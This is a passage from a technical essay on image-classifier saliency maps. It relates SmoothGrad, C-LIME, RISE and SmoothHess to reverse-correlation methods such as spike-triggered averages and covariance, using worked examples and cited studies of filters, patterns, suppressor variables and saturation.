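Multiplying both sides of the lemma by $C^{-1}$ turns the right-hand side into the average gradient over noisy copies of $x_0$, which is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples. The left-hand side becomes the whitened STA without the division by the mean response, which changes only the map's scale. Here the STA's stimuli are noisy copies of a photograph, and we average their deviations from the photograph instead of from mid-grey, weighted by the response. If the pixels are independent, whitening just means dividing by the noise variance.

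A two-pixel unit illustrates the equality. Let $S(x) = \max(0,\ 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5)$, and add noise of variance 1 around $x_0 = (0,0)$. The gradient is $(3,4)$ when the unit is on and $(0,0)$ when it is off. The unit is on when $3x_1 + 4x_2$ exceeds 5, which is one standard deviation above the sum's mean of zero. This happens for 15.87 per cent of noise images, so the average gradient is $0.1587 \times (3,4) = (0.476, 0.635)$.

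Reverse correlation gives the same numbers from the responses alone. Let $z$ be the noise image's component along the filter's direction, $(0.6,0.8)$. The response is $5\max(0, z-1)$, and the mean of $z$ times this response is $5 \times 0.1587 = 0.793$. The components at right angles to the filter average to zero, so the response-weighted mean is $0.793 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.476, 0.635)$. Dividing by the mean response of 0.417 gives $(1.14, 1.52)$, which is the same pattern.

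The gradient map at $x_0$ is zero everywhere because the unit is off there. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers both averages to $(0.068, 0.091)$, and at 0.25 they are about 0.0001 for each pixel. The STA matches the gradient at a single image only in the limit as the noise goes to zero.

### Why the kinks do no harm

The derivative of this unit is undefined on the line $3x_1+4x_2=5$, where the ReLU switches on. Gaussian noise lands exactly on that line with probability zero, so the kink does not affect the average gradient. Integration by parts also still holds. Splitting the integral at the kink adds two boundary terms, which cancel because the response has the same value on both sides. The same argument applies to max pooling, which also produces kinks without jumps.

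The lemma would fail if the response had a jump. For example, a response that is 1 for a positive pixel and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists. Its average gradient is therefore zero, but its covariance with unit noise around zero is 0.40. Borji and Lin computed their classification images from this kind of response, because they recorded only the winning class. That label jumps from one class to another and is flat everywhere else, so averaging its gradients would give a blank map.

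Let $h(x) = \mathbb E[S(x+\delta)]$ be the unit's mean response to noisy copies of $x$, which is a blurred version of $S$. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient map of $h$. Reverse correlation with Gaussian noise also estimates the gradient of $h$, even when $S$ has jumps. The map can still be grainy because the blurring is across neighbouring images rather than neighbouring pixels.

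### The best linear fit around an image

LIME explains a prediction by perturbing the input, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyse a version for continuous inputs that they call C-LIME. It draws Gaussian perturbations around $x_0$ and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, without the original LIME's distance weighting or sparsity penalty.

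Their proof that C-LIME converges to the same map as SmoothGrad takes two steps. C-LIME looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise $\mathbb E[(w\cdot a + b - S(a))^2]$, where $a = x_0+\delta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb E[S(a)] - w\cdot x_0$. Substituting this into the corresponding equation for $w$ leaves $Cw = \mathrm{cov}(a, S(a))$, so

$$w = C^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a,\ S(a)\big)$$

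By Stein's lemma, this $w$ is the average gradient. The whitened STA is also a least-squares regression, so all three methods estimate the same $w$. SmoothGrad can therefore be interpreted as the best linear description of the network over a Gaussian distribution of images centered on $x_0$.

The regression step holds for any noise distribution, but Stein's lemma requires Gaussian noise. The earlier unit with the filter $(2,1)$ has a gradient that is always a multiple of $(2,1)$, yet regression on black-and-white pixels can give the two pixels equal weight. *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, by Luo, Barut and Jin, defines its saliency map as the best linear fit for any noise with mean zero, and states that the map would equal SmoothGrad exactly if the network were linear near the image. For Gaussian noise, linearity is unnecessary because the lemma guarantees equality for any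 ReLU network.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence of SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small networks trained on tabular data with 2, 11 and 15 features. The distance between the two explanations shrank as they added perturbations, and about 100 were enough. That figure does not apply to photographs, which have far more features. In their theoretical bounds, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's grows slightly faster than the number of features itself. Each backward pass gives SmoothGrad a derivative for every pixel, while each forward pass gives C-LIME a single number. For a linear unit, one gradient is exact, but a white-noise STA over a full-size colour photograph needs millions of responses.

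Centering the noise on a photograph adds another source of error. The unit's response to the photograph, $c$, multiplies every noise image but carries no information about any pixel. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it adds an error of $c/(\sigma\sqrt N)$ to each pixel's estimate, which becomes very large as $\sigma$ shrinks. Luo, Barut and Jin avoid this by subtracting $c$ from the response to each noisy image, which leaves the expected map unchanged.

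They also reduce the number of samples needed by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and using highly correlated noise. This let them make maps for VGG-19 with 10,000 responses per colour channel. But they point out that changing the noise covariance also changes what the map estimates. A reference map made with correlated noise should be compared with a SmoothGrad map that uses the same noise, and even then the penalty will favour flat patches that the SmoothGrad map may not have.

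### Interactions between pixels

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for two pixels measures how much brightening one changes the effect of brightening the other, which is a common definition of their interaction. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and averaging it over noisy copies of an image still gives zero.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, take the Hessian of the blurred function $h$ instead. They prove that it can be estimated from ordinary gradients:

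$$\nabla^2 h(x_0) = \mathbb E\big[\,C^{-1}\delta\;\nabla S(x_0+\delta)^T\big]$$

The proof moves both derivatives onto the Gaussian density, which is smooth, so we never have to differentiate the network twice. For the two-pixel unit above, the entry linking pixels 1 and 2 is 0.581, although the average of the unit's own second derivatives is zero. The interaction comes from the threshold, since pixel 2 has an effect only when the unit is on, and brightening pixel 1 makes that more likely.

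This result connects gradients to spike-triggered covariance. With noise of variance 1 and a non-negative response, applying Stein's lemma twice gives $\mathbb E[S\,\delta\delta^T] - \mathbb E[S]\,I = \nabla^2 h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Dividing by the mean response and measuring the spread around the STA, as STC does, yields

$$a = \nabla \log h(x_0), \qquad \Delta C = \nabla^2 \log h(x_0)$$

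The STA is thus the slope of the logarithm of the blurred response, and the STC matrix is the curvature of that logarithm. For the unit $|x_1|$ at zero, this formula gives the eigenvalue of 1 found earlier. Because STC uses the logarithm and SmoothHess does not, the two methods can identify different interactions. For example, a response that grows exponentially along one filter has a non-zero SmoothHess matrix, but its $\Delta C$ is zero because its logarithm is a straight line.

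Torop and colleagues checked SmoothHess on a network trained to output $Kx_1x_2$, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the correct average interaction is 2.5, and SmoothHess came close to this at all but the smallest noise levels. A common alternative, which replaces every ReLU with a smooth curve and takes the ordinary Hessian, reached 2.5 only for a narrow range of smoothing levels.

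They also measured how well each map predicts the network's responses to other images near $x_0$. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error within a distance of 0.25 was 0.30 for the gradient, 0.013 for SmoothGrad and 0.00098 for SmoothGrad with SmoothHess. Within a distance of 1, the errors were 5.0, 0.49 and 0.12. SmoothGrad was bound to do well here, because it is the best linear fit over noisy images around $x_0$, and they matched the noise level to the test distance. The size of the gap is more informative, because a distance of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values is only about 0.018 per value, and even over such small changes the gradient at $x_0$ predicted the network's responses poorly.

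SmoothHess and STC both need to store an entry for every pair of pixels, which is manageable for CIFAR-10 but takes a lot of memory for full-size photographs.

### Random masks

RISE uses reverse correlation with masks instead of noise. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply an image by a random mask that keeps some pixels and blackens others, record the network's score for a class, and repeat with many masks. The importance of a pixel is the expected score given that the mask keeps it:

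$$R_j = \mathbb E[S \mid M_j = 1] = \frac{\mathbb E[S\,M_j]}{\mathbb E[M_j]}$$

The numerator is a response-weighted average, so a RISE map is an STA whose stimuli are masks.

Suppose each pixel is visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. Write $D_j$ for the mean effect of revealing pixel $j$, averaged over what else is visible. The covariance between the mask and the score is then

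$$\mathrm{cov}(M_j, S) = p(1-p)\,D_j, \qquad D_j = \mathbb E[S\mid M_j=1] - \mathbb E[S\mid M_j=0]$$

This is Stein's lemma for on–off stimuli, with the mask's variance, $p(1-p)$, in place of $C$ and a difference between two responses in place of the derivative. It holds for any function, even one with jumps.

RISE does not subtract the mean score, so its map is $R_j = \mathbb E[S] + (1-p)D_j$. The added constant can hide which pixels lower the response and which have no effect. For the unit $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and the image $(3,1,5)$, with each pixel visible half of the time, revealing pixel 1 raises the response by 2.5 on average, revealing pixel 2 lowers it by 0.5, and revealing pixel 3 has no effect. The RISE scores are 2.5, 1 and 1.25, so the irrelevant pixel 3 gets a positive score and ranks above pixel 2. Subtracting the mean response of 1.25 gives 1.25, −0.25 and 0, which correctly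 show the sign of each effect and that pixel 3 has none.

Even after this correction, a mask map and SmoothGrad measure different things. Revealing a pixel changes it from black to its value in the photograph, so for a linear unit the effect is the weight times the pixel value. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same result for a linear unit. SmoothGrad gives only the weight, which can be large even where the pixel is already black and masking has no effect. For the unit above, the mask effects of +2.5 and −0.5 also differ from the integrated gradients values of +3 and −1, because the two methods average over different partly darkened images.

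In practice, RISE does not mask each pixel independently but draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it by smooth interpolation and shifts it by a random amount. The masks then take values between 0 and 1, and neighbouring pixels tend to be visible together. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that scattered black pixels can change the network's score sharply, much as adversarial noise does, and that an image has far too many pixel masks to sample well.

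As a result, each pixel's score includes some of its neighbours' effects, as in an STA computed with correlated noise. Whitening could undo this for a linear score, but RISE does not whiten, and with masks this smooth, whitening would mostly amplify sampling error. A RISE map can therefore be evidence that a region matters, but it is a poor reference for deciding which pixels within the region matter.

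### What agreement and disagreement imply

A SmoothGrad map will match an STA built from noisy copies of the same photograph, whatever the network has learned. The two would match even for a network with random weights, or for a classifier that relies on snow to recognise wolves. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the map explains the prediction or that the network uses sensible features.

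Comparing the two maps is still a useful test of the software. The maps come from different computations, so a mismatch can reveal that the code took the derivative of the wrong unit, scaled the image differently in the two procedures or discarded the map's signs, or that there were too few noise images. For a fair comparison, both maps must use the same centre image, noise covariance and output, since a class score and a class probability have different gradients. The noisy pixels must also stay unclipped, because clipping them to the displayable range makes the noise non-Gaussian. If the maps still differ, the sampling error of both averages shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

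The result is more informative for methods that alter the gradient. For example, no theorem relates guided backpropagation to the STA, but an experimenter can average its maps over the same noisy images and compare the average with the STA, allowing for an overall difference in scale. If they differ by more than sampling error, guided backpropagation is not computing an average derivative of the unit's response. A later section works through a small network in which it misses a pixel entirely. The map may still be useful for some purposes, but its users cannot read its values as the effect of brightening a pixel and need to give them another meaning.

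A plain gradient map can differ from an STA without either being wrong. With noise of 10 per cent of the pixel range, a noisy copy of a 224 by 224 colour photograph lies about 39 pixel ranges from the original in straight-line distance. The network may cross many ReLU thresholds over that distance, so the STA describes a large neighbourhood while the gradient map describes one point. An STA built around mid-grey is even further from a gradient map of a photograph. Disagreement between the two maps shows that the unit's derivative varies between images, but it does not show that the gradient is incorrect at either one.

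### What smoothing gains and loses

SmoothGrad describes a blurred version of the network, and the noise level $\sigma$ sets the amount of blur. More noise makes the map less sensitive to small changes in the image. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues prove that if the response never exceeds $F$ in size, moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the SmoothGrad map by at most $2Fr/\sigma^2$. Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound proportional to the network's largest gradient divided by $\sigma$. Their constant of one half is too small, since the map of $|x|$ changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero, but the dependence on $\sigma$ is right. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues also tested attacks that slightly alter an image to change its map but not its predicted class, and found SmoothGrad more robust than the gradient and integrated gradients on most measures.

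Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested how stable the maps are to retraining. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps of the same test images. Smoothing with noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map from 0.061 to 0.122, where 1 would mean identical sets. The number of shared pixels rose from about 57 to about 110. Smoothing also increased the overlap between different architectures, from 0.025 to 0.068 for ResNet50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer.

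These overlaps are still low, and stability is not accuracy. Two networks trained on different photographs may rely on different pixels, so accurate maps of them may differ, whereas a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Ye and Farnia partly accept this and recommend stability for people who want to learn about the subject of the photographs, and fidelity for those who want to debug one network. They define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed gradient map, and prove an upper limit on the loss of fidelity that grows in proportion to $\sigma$. But a SmoothGrad map that differs from the unsmoothed gradient is still an exact gradient of $h$, apart from sampling error, so it is unfaithful only as a description of the network's behaviour at the original image.

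A related trade-off is between a map's simplicity and its faithfulness to the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the grain in a gradient map reflects sharp changes in the function the ReLU network has learned, rather than noise. They treat SmoothGrad and similar methods as filters that remove those changes. They measure complexity by a map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. In a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this frequency fell from 0.390 for the gradient to 0.286 for SmoothGrad, 0.300 for guided backpropagation and 0.293 for Grad-CAM. In a pretrained ResNet50, SmoothGrad lowered it only from 0.263 to 0.247, while Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.133 and guided backpropagation raised it to 0.294.

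Mehrpanah and colleagues call the size of this change the explanation gap and use it as a proxy for unfaithfulness. The proxy is convenient, but it ignores where the bright areas are, so shifting a map sideways or turning it upside down would leave a gap of zero. This invariance is a serious defect for a claim about location, although they count it as an advantage. They also report a gap of zero for guided backpropagation in networks with smooth activation functions, presumably because those networks have no ReLUs for the method to modify.

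Their more useful experiment changes the network instead of the map. They retrained the Imagenette network with a smoothed version of the ReLU, and the average frequency of its plain gradient maps fell from 0.390 to 0.202. Applying SmoothGrad to this network lowered it only to 0.196, so there was little left for smoothing to remove. However, the smoother maps belong to a different network, so they don't help someone who has to explain a ReLU network already in use.

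## Where the linearity assumption fails

Under Gaussian noise, reverse correlation and SmoothGrad agree even when both maps are blank, and that can happen for a unit that responds to almost every image. Take

$$S(x) = |3x_1 + 4x_2|$$

with noise of variance 1 around mid-grey. As with the earlier unit $|x_1|$, a noise image and its negative cancel in the STA, which is zero. The gradient is $(3,4)$ for half of the images and $(-3,-4)$ for the other half, so the mean gradient is zero as well. Anyone who used either map to locate the pixels behind the response would conclude that there are none.

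This unit still fits the linear-nonlinear model, with $(3,4)$ as its filter and the absolute value as its function $f$. It fails only the extra condition that the response-weighted mean of $w \cdot x$ be nonzero. Many units deeper in a network do not fit the model, because no single filter describes them.

### Units that ignore the sign of contrast

Second-order methods recover the missing filter. Write $u = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. The slope of $|u|$ jumps from −1 to 1 as $u$ passes through zero. The noise gives $u$ a standard deviation of 5, and blurring the response spreads the jump over that distribution. The curvature at zero is therefore twice the Gaussian density there, or $2 \times 0.0798 = 0.16$. In terms of pixels, the expected Hessian (the Hessian of the blurred response) is

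$$0.16 \times \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its leading eigenvector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction of the filter, with an eigenvalue of 3.99, and the other eigenvalue is zero. Dividing by the mean response, which is also 3.99, gives the STC matrix, whose only non-zero eigenvalue is 1. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, which suits this unit because brightening a pixel has no fixed effect on its response.

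Adding noise to a photograph gives a different result from adding noise to a mid-grey image. The mean gradient is $(2.5, 3.4)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-2.5, -3.4)$ at $(-1,-1)$. A SmoothGrad map of one photograph can therefore be informative even if the STA around mid-grey is blank, but its signs apply only to that photograph.

The complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex behave like this unit, with an additional indifference to exact position. Rajan and colleagues give the standard model, which squares the outputs of two filters and adds them:

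$$r = f\big[(k_1 \cdot x)^2 + (k_2 \cdot x)^2\big]$$

The filters are striped patches of the same orientation, with the stripes of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the first filter's output to a grating at phase $\varphi$ is $A\cos\varphi$, the second's is $A\sin\varphi$, and the squares sum to $A^2$ at every phase. Reversing the contrast changes the sign of both outputs but not their squares. The STA of such a cell is zero, while STC with Gaussian noise recovers the plane that contains both filters.

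Convolutional networks can build the same indifference from ReLUs, because $\max(0,z) + \max(0,-z) = |z|$. Fu traced an example in AlexNet, the five-convolution classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. First-layer channels 5 and 47 have Gabor kernels with opposite contrast preferences. Given a picture of a square, one channel responds to the east edge and the other to the west edge, and each ReLU removes the negative response to the opposite edge. Reversing the contrast swaps the channels' edges. After pooling, a second-layer channel that Fu calls Conv2 unit 132 adds the two channels' outputs, and its output maps for the original and reversed pictures are nearly identical.

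Fu kept only these two input channels to show how simple the mechanism is, so the demonstration does not establish how invariant the full unit is. It does show a problem with interpreting weights directly. One published method visualizes a second-layer kernel by summing the first-layer kernels, weighted by the second-layer weights. Two opposite Gabors would largely cancel in that sum, just as opposite noise images cancel in the STA.

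Exact cancellation requires equal weights, and trained weights are rarely equal. With weights $a$ and $b$ on the two ReLUs, the response is

$$a\max(0,z) + b\max(0,-z) = \tfrac{a-b}{2}\,z + \tfrac{a+b}{2}\,|z|$$

and only the first term contributes to the STA around mid-grey. For $a=1$ and $b=0.8$, the average gradient is 0.1 times the filter, compared with 0.5 times for a single ReLU. The STA then has the right shape but is so faint that matching the signal-to-noise ratio of a single ReLU takes about 22 times as many noise images. A blank-looking STA from a modest number of images is weak evidence that a unit has no preferred pattern.

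### What spike-triggered covariance misses

STC works well for a unit with one or two filters, but its signal weakens as the number of filters grows. Suppose a unit sums the squared outputs of $K$ orthogonal filters. With noise of variance 1, each filter has an eigenvalue of $2/K$, which is 1 for two filters and 0.02 for a hundred. Chance eigenvalues also shrink, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, because a sum of many squares varies less relative to its mean. The number of images needed therefore grows in proportion to $K$. This may partly explain why Csikor and colleagues needed 100 million noise images to find a pattern in the second layer of their model.

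After the filters are found, the function that combines them is still unknown. Tabulating it with ten bins per filter takes 1,000 entries for three filters and $10^{14}$ for fourteen, which explains why physiologists' complete models stop at about three filters.

STC cannot detect some units at any sample size. For example, a unit might respond with 1 if the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each pixel's effect depends on the signs of the other two, so it averages out over single pixels and over pairs, and both the STA and the STC matrix are zero. The effect appears only in the third-order average of $y\,x_1x_2x_3$, which is 0.25. The STA and STC are the first two levels of the Wiener-Volterra series, which describes a response with linear, quadratic, cubic and higher terms. Rajan and colleagues point out that a sharp nonlinearity can require many terms even if the unit's underlying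 sensitivity is simple. The cubic level is already large, with about 684 million distinct entries for a patch of 40 by 40 pixels.

For a full-size colour photograph, even the quadratic level takes about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only the leading eigenvectors of their smoothed Hessian. Power iteration does this by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix until the vector's direction settles. Power iteration never has to store the matrix, because the matrix's product with a vector $v$ is the average of $C^{-1}\delta\,(\nabla S \cdot v)$ over the noise images. This removes the memory problem but leaves the sampling error, and it helps only if a few eigenvectors dominate.

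### Photographs as stimuli

Photographs drive deep units better than white noise does, but their pixels are correlated, so the STA needs whitening, which magnifies sampling errors. Suppose a linear unit reads only pixel 1, and pixels 1 and 2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The unwhitened STA is $(1, 0.8)$, which whitening turns into the correct $(1, 0)$. If sampling error makes the measured STA $(1, 0.85)$, whitening gives $(0.89, 0.14)$ instead. At a correlation of 0.99, the same error of 0.05 in pixel 2 gives $(-1.5, 2.5)$.

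More images would reduce those errors, but not the bias that Lesica and colleagues found when a nonlinear unit receives asymmetric stimuli. This bias can give weight to a pixel that the unit ignores. Consider three equally likely images, $(-1, \tfrac13)$, $(0, -\tfrac23)$ and $(1, \tfrac13)$, and a unit that computes $\max(0, x_1)$. The two pixels are uncorrelated, but pixel 2 is bright whenever pixel 1 differs from mid-grey in either direction. The responses are 0, 0 and 1, which the formula $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ fits exactly. Regression, and hence the whitened STA, therefore gives the two pixels equal weight.

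Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Maximally informative dimensions*, measured how large this error can be with real photographs. They simulated a simple cell that applies one oriented filter to a patch of a black-and-white photograph and fires if the result, plus noise, exceeds a threshold. The whitened STA had a dot product of only 0.14 with the true filter, where 1 would be a perfect match. This puts it about 82 degrees from the filter, close to the 90 degrees expected of an unrelated pattern. Neither the noise nor a shortage of spikes explains the error, because they weighted each patch by its exact firing probability instead of by simulated spikes. The error also grew as the threshold became sharper.

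### Searching for informative directions

The remedy that Sharpee and colleagues propose does not rely on averages of the stimuli. Choose a candidate filter $v$ and compute $u = v \cdot x$ for every image. Make one histogram of these values, $P(u)$, and a second in which each image counts in proportion to its response, $P(u \mid \text{spike})$. If the response depends on $u$, the two histograms differ, and their difference in bits is

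$$I(v) = \int P(u \mid \text{spike})\,\log_2 \frac{P(u \mid \text{spike})}{P(u)}\; du$$

A search then adjusts $v$ to maximize $I(v)$. No direction can carry more information than the unit's whole response, and for a one-filter unit the true filter reaches that limit whatever the image distribution. In the simple-cell simulation, about 50,000 spikes were enough to find a filter whose dot product with the true filter was 0.9.

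The experimenter can also use the limit to test whether one filter is enough. Physiologists have to repeat their stimuli to estimate the limit, but for a ReLU unit it is the mean of $(y/\bar y)\log_2(y/\bar y)$ over the images. If the information captured by the best single direction is below the limit by more than sampling error, the experimenter searches for two directions together.

For a simulated complex cell, Sharpee and colleagues found that one direction captured about 60 per cent of the information. A random direction was also quite likely to reach 60 per cent, because correlations in photographs make almost any filter's output partly predictable from any other's. A good score for a single map should therefore be compared with the scores of random directions. Two directions recovered the plane spanned by the cell's filters with a match of about 0.8.

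$I(v)$ has local peaks, so the search must sometimes accept a worse direction to escape one. Searching for two directions also takes longer than searching for one. According to Rajan and colleagues, the number of spikes needed grows exponentially with the number of filters, because each filter adds a dimension to the histogram. If the images are correlated and the search uses fewer directions than the unit has filters, the best direction may lie outside the space of the true filters. A unit in a deep network can easily have more filters than any such search could handle.

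Quadratic models avoid the exponential growth by assuming a particular way that the filters combine. They describe the response as $f(k \cdot x,\ x^TQx)$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors act as filters, and their squared outputs add. Rajan and colleagues used photographs to test an information-maximising version on a simulated cell whose $Q$ was a random, highly structured 500 by 500 matrix. They recovered $Q$ with an error of about 1 per cent by building it from 400 smooth bumps instead of fitting each entry. Without a simplification like this, the data needed grow with the square of the number of pixels, and a full-size colour photograph would require 11.3 billion parameters. Other versions make the fit a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, but they fix the shape of $f$ in advance and can give the wrong filters if the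 real $f$ is different.

The assumption that squares add also fits network units less well than it fits model complex cells. It works for a single pair of opposite ReLUs, which computes $|z|$, the square root of $z^2$. But two pairs compute $|z_1| + |z_2|$, which is 5 for $(5,0)$ and 7 for $(3,4)$, although the squares add up to 25 in both cases.

With a network, an experimenter can skip much of this by collecting gradients. If a unit's response depends on the image only through $K$ filters, its gradient at any image, whether a photograph or noise, is a weighted sum of those filters. Averaging the products $\nabla S\,\nabla S^T$ keeps opposite gradients from cancelling, and for $|3x_1 + 4x_2|$ it gives exactly the matrix $(9, 12;\ 12, 16)$. The eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues lie in the space of the filters, although a filter will be missing if it has no effect on the response near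 any of the images. The result comes from the same derivatives as a gradient map, so it isn't an independent check on one, but it can show whether a single map summarizes the unit reasonably well. If the gradients from many photographs point in hundreds of different directions, no single filter will describe the unit.

### Two correct maps of a linear unit

Even for a perfectly linear unit, it can be unclear which map is the right one. Let pixel 1 contain a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as a change in the lighting, and let pixel 2 contain the disturbance alone. A unit that computes

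$$y = x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

recovers the signal exactly. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and have variance 1, the covariance between each pixel and the response is $(1, 0)$. The gradient shows which pixels the unit uses, and the covariance shows which pixel carries the signal.

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear models to read a mental process from many sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discuss which methods allow conclusions about the brain itself, such as those a surgeon needs when deciding where to remove tissue. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, carried the idea over to image classifiers. They call the weights $w$ that extract the output the filter, and the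 direction in which the data change as the output changes the pattern:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

This pattern is the unwhitened STA, up to scale, with the network's own images as stimuli. Whitening converts a pattern into a filter. In the example, the pixels have the covariance matrix $(2, 1;\ 1, 1)$, and multiplying $(1, 0)$ by its inverse gives $(1, -1)$. The unwhitened STA of $(1, 0.8)$ from the correlated-pixel example is therefore wrong as a filter but correct as a pattern, because pixel 2 varies with the unit's response even though the unit gives it no weight. In white noise the pixels are uncorrelated, so filter and pattern coincide, and reverse correlation with white noise can't reveal which pixels carry a signal in photographs.

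A filter can be a very misleading guide to the signal. If pixel 2 records the disturbance at a tenth of its strength, so that $x_2 = 0.1d$, the unit has to compute $x_1 - 10x_2$ to cancel the disturbance. The signal's pattern is still $(1, 0)$, but a gradient map gives pixel 2, which contains no signal, a value ten times larger in magnitude than pixel 1's. As Kindermans and colleagues observe, the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights.

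Pixel 2 is a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) define a suppressor as a variable that carries no information about the target itself but is statistically related to one that does, so a model can use it to remove irrelevant variation. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because baseline blood pressure changes with age, a good model gives age a weight to correct for its effect. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) suggests that parts of a photograph's background that capture the general lighting could play this role.

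Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list methods that assign importance to suppressors, including the gradient, integrated gradients and LIME. Guided backpropagation also does this, because a linear unit has no ReLUs for it to modify, so its map is the gradient. For an image with $s=1$ and $d=3$, the pixel values are $(4, 3)$ and the response is 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns +4 to pixel 1 and −3 to pixel 2.

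*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats the credit given to pixel 2 as a mistake, since the subtraction removes everything that pixel contained. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues go further and question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all, since the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor. They also say that in a similar two-variable model, intervening on the suppressor would not change the output.

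Changing the lighting in the scene alters both pixels but leaves the unit's response the same. Painting over pixel 2 in the image file, or getting dust on that part of the camera's sensor, changes only that pixel, and the response changes too. Someone checking whether the classifier will still work with a faulty sensor therefore needs the filter. But the filter would mislead someone who wants to learn from the classifier which part of a scan shows the disease, and who needs the pattern instead. If the question is what the network uses, the pattern also gives false positives, because it marks pixels that merely correlate with the response.

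Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to deep networks with two methods. PatternNet runs ordinary backpropagation but replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern learned from training images. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the product of weight and pattern, which for the two-pixel unit is $(1, 0)$. With ReLUs, Kindermans and colleagues learn separate patterns for images that switch a neuron on and images that leave it off, because the neuron has to cancel disturbances only in the images that switch it on.

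They tested the patterns on VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. For each neuron, they estimated the signal in its input, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the readout should not be able to predict the output. Using the weights as the signal direction worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction. The learned patterns did much better in all layers, and the two-part version did best in the final, fully connected layers.

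The comparison favours the patterns because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising the same measure, although they tested them on new images. The poor result for the weights is more informative because it implies that the filter and the pattern point in quite different directions in most of VGG-16, as they do in the two-pixel example. It does not show that the gradient misidentifies what the neurons use.

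### Saturated responses

A gradient can also be zero at a pixel whose removal would change the response completely. The one-pixel network introduced with integrated gradients had this problem, and a second pixel makes it harder to fix. Let

$$S(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

with black pixels at 0. The response rises with the total brightness until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. Three methods give the following scores to pixels 1 and 2:

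| Image | Gradient | Drop when one pixel turns black | Integrated gradients, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the first image, blackening pixel 1 lowers the response from 1 to 0. An occlusion map shows this drop, but the gradient map is blank. In the second image, either pixel alone saturates the unit, so covering one at a time doesn't change the response, and the occlusion map is blank too. A patch large enough to cover both pixels would reveal the dependence, as would random masks, which sometimes hide both. If each pixel is visible half of the time, revealing one raises the response by 0.5 on average.

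Noise helps only if it is strong enough to reach the sloping part of the response. Around $(3,0)$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives an average gradient of $(0.08, 0.08)$, and halving the noise reduces both values to about 0.002. An average gradient does not account for a pixel's current value, so the two pixels get equal values even though pixel 2 is black and contributes nothing to the response.

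Saturation at the output is often less serious than saturation inside the network. In a two-class network, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the class scores. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. It is the same for every pixel, so the heatmap looks the same after rescaling. A saturated unit in a hidden layer removes only its own contribution from the map, which can still look complete.

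Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were both designed for this problem. DeepLIFT, by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image. Both methods replace the local slope with a comparison between two images, so the result depends on the reference image, or baseline. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, 1-x)$ responds to darkness, and its response to a black pixel ($x = 0$) is 1. Integrated gradients gives that pixel a score of 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white baseline ($x = 1$).

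## Where the stationarity assumption fails

Physiologists who call a receptive field stationary usually mean that the same filter describes the cell throughout a recording. This is often untrue of living tissue. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) report in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* that retinal cells tend to lose sensitivity after many hours of recording. They repeated a checkerboard test at the end of their mouse recordings to find cells whose fields had changed.

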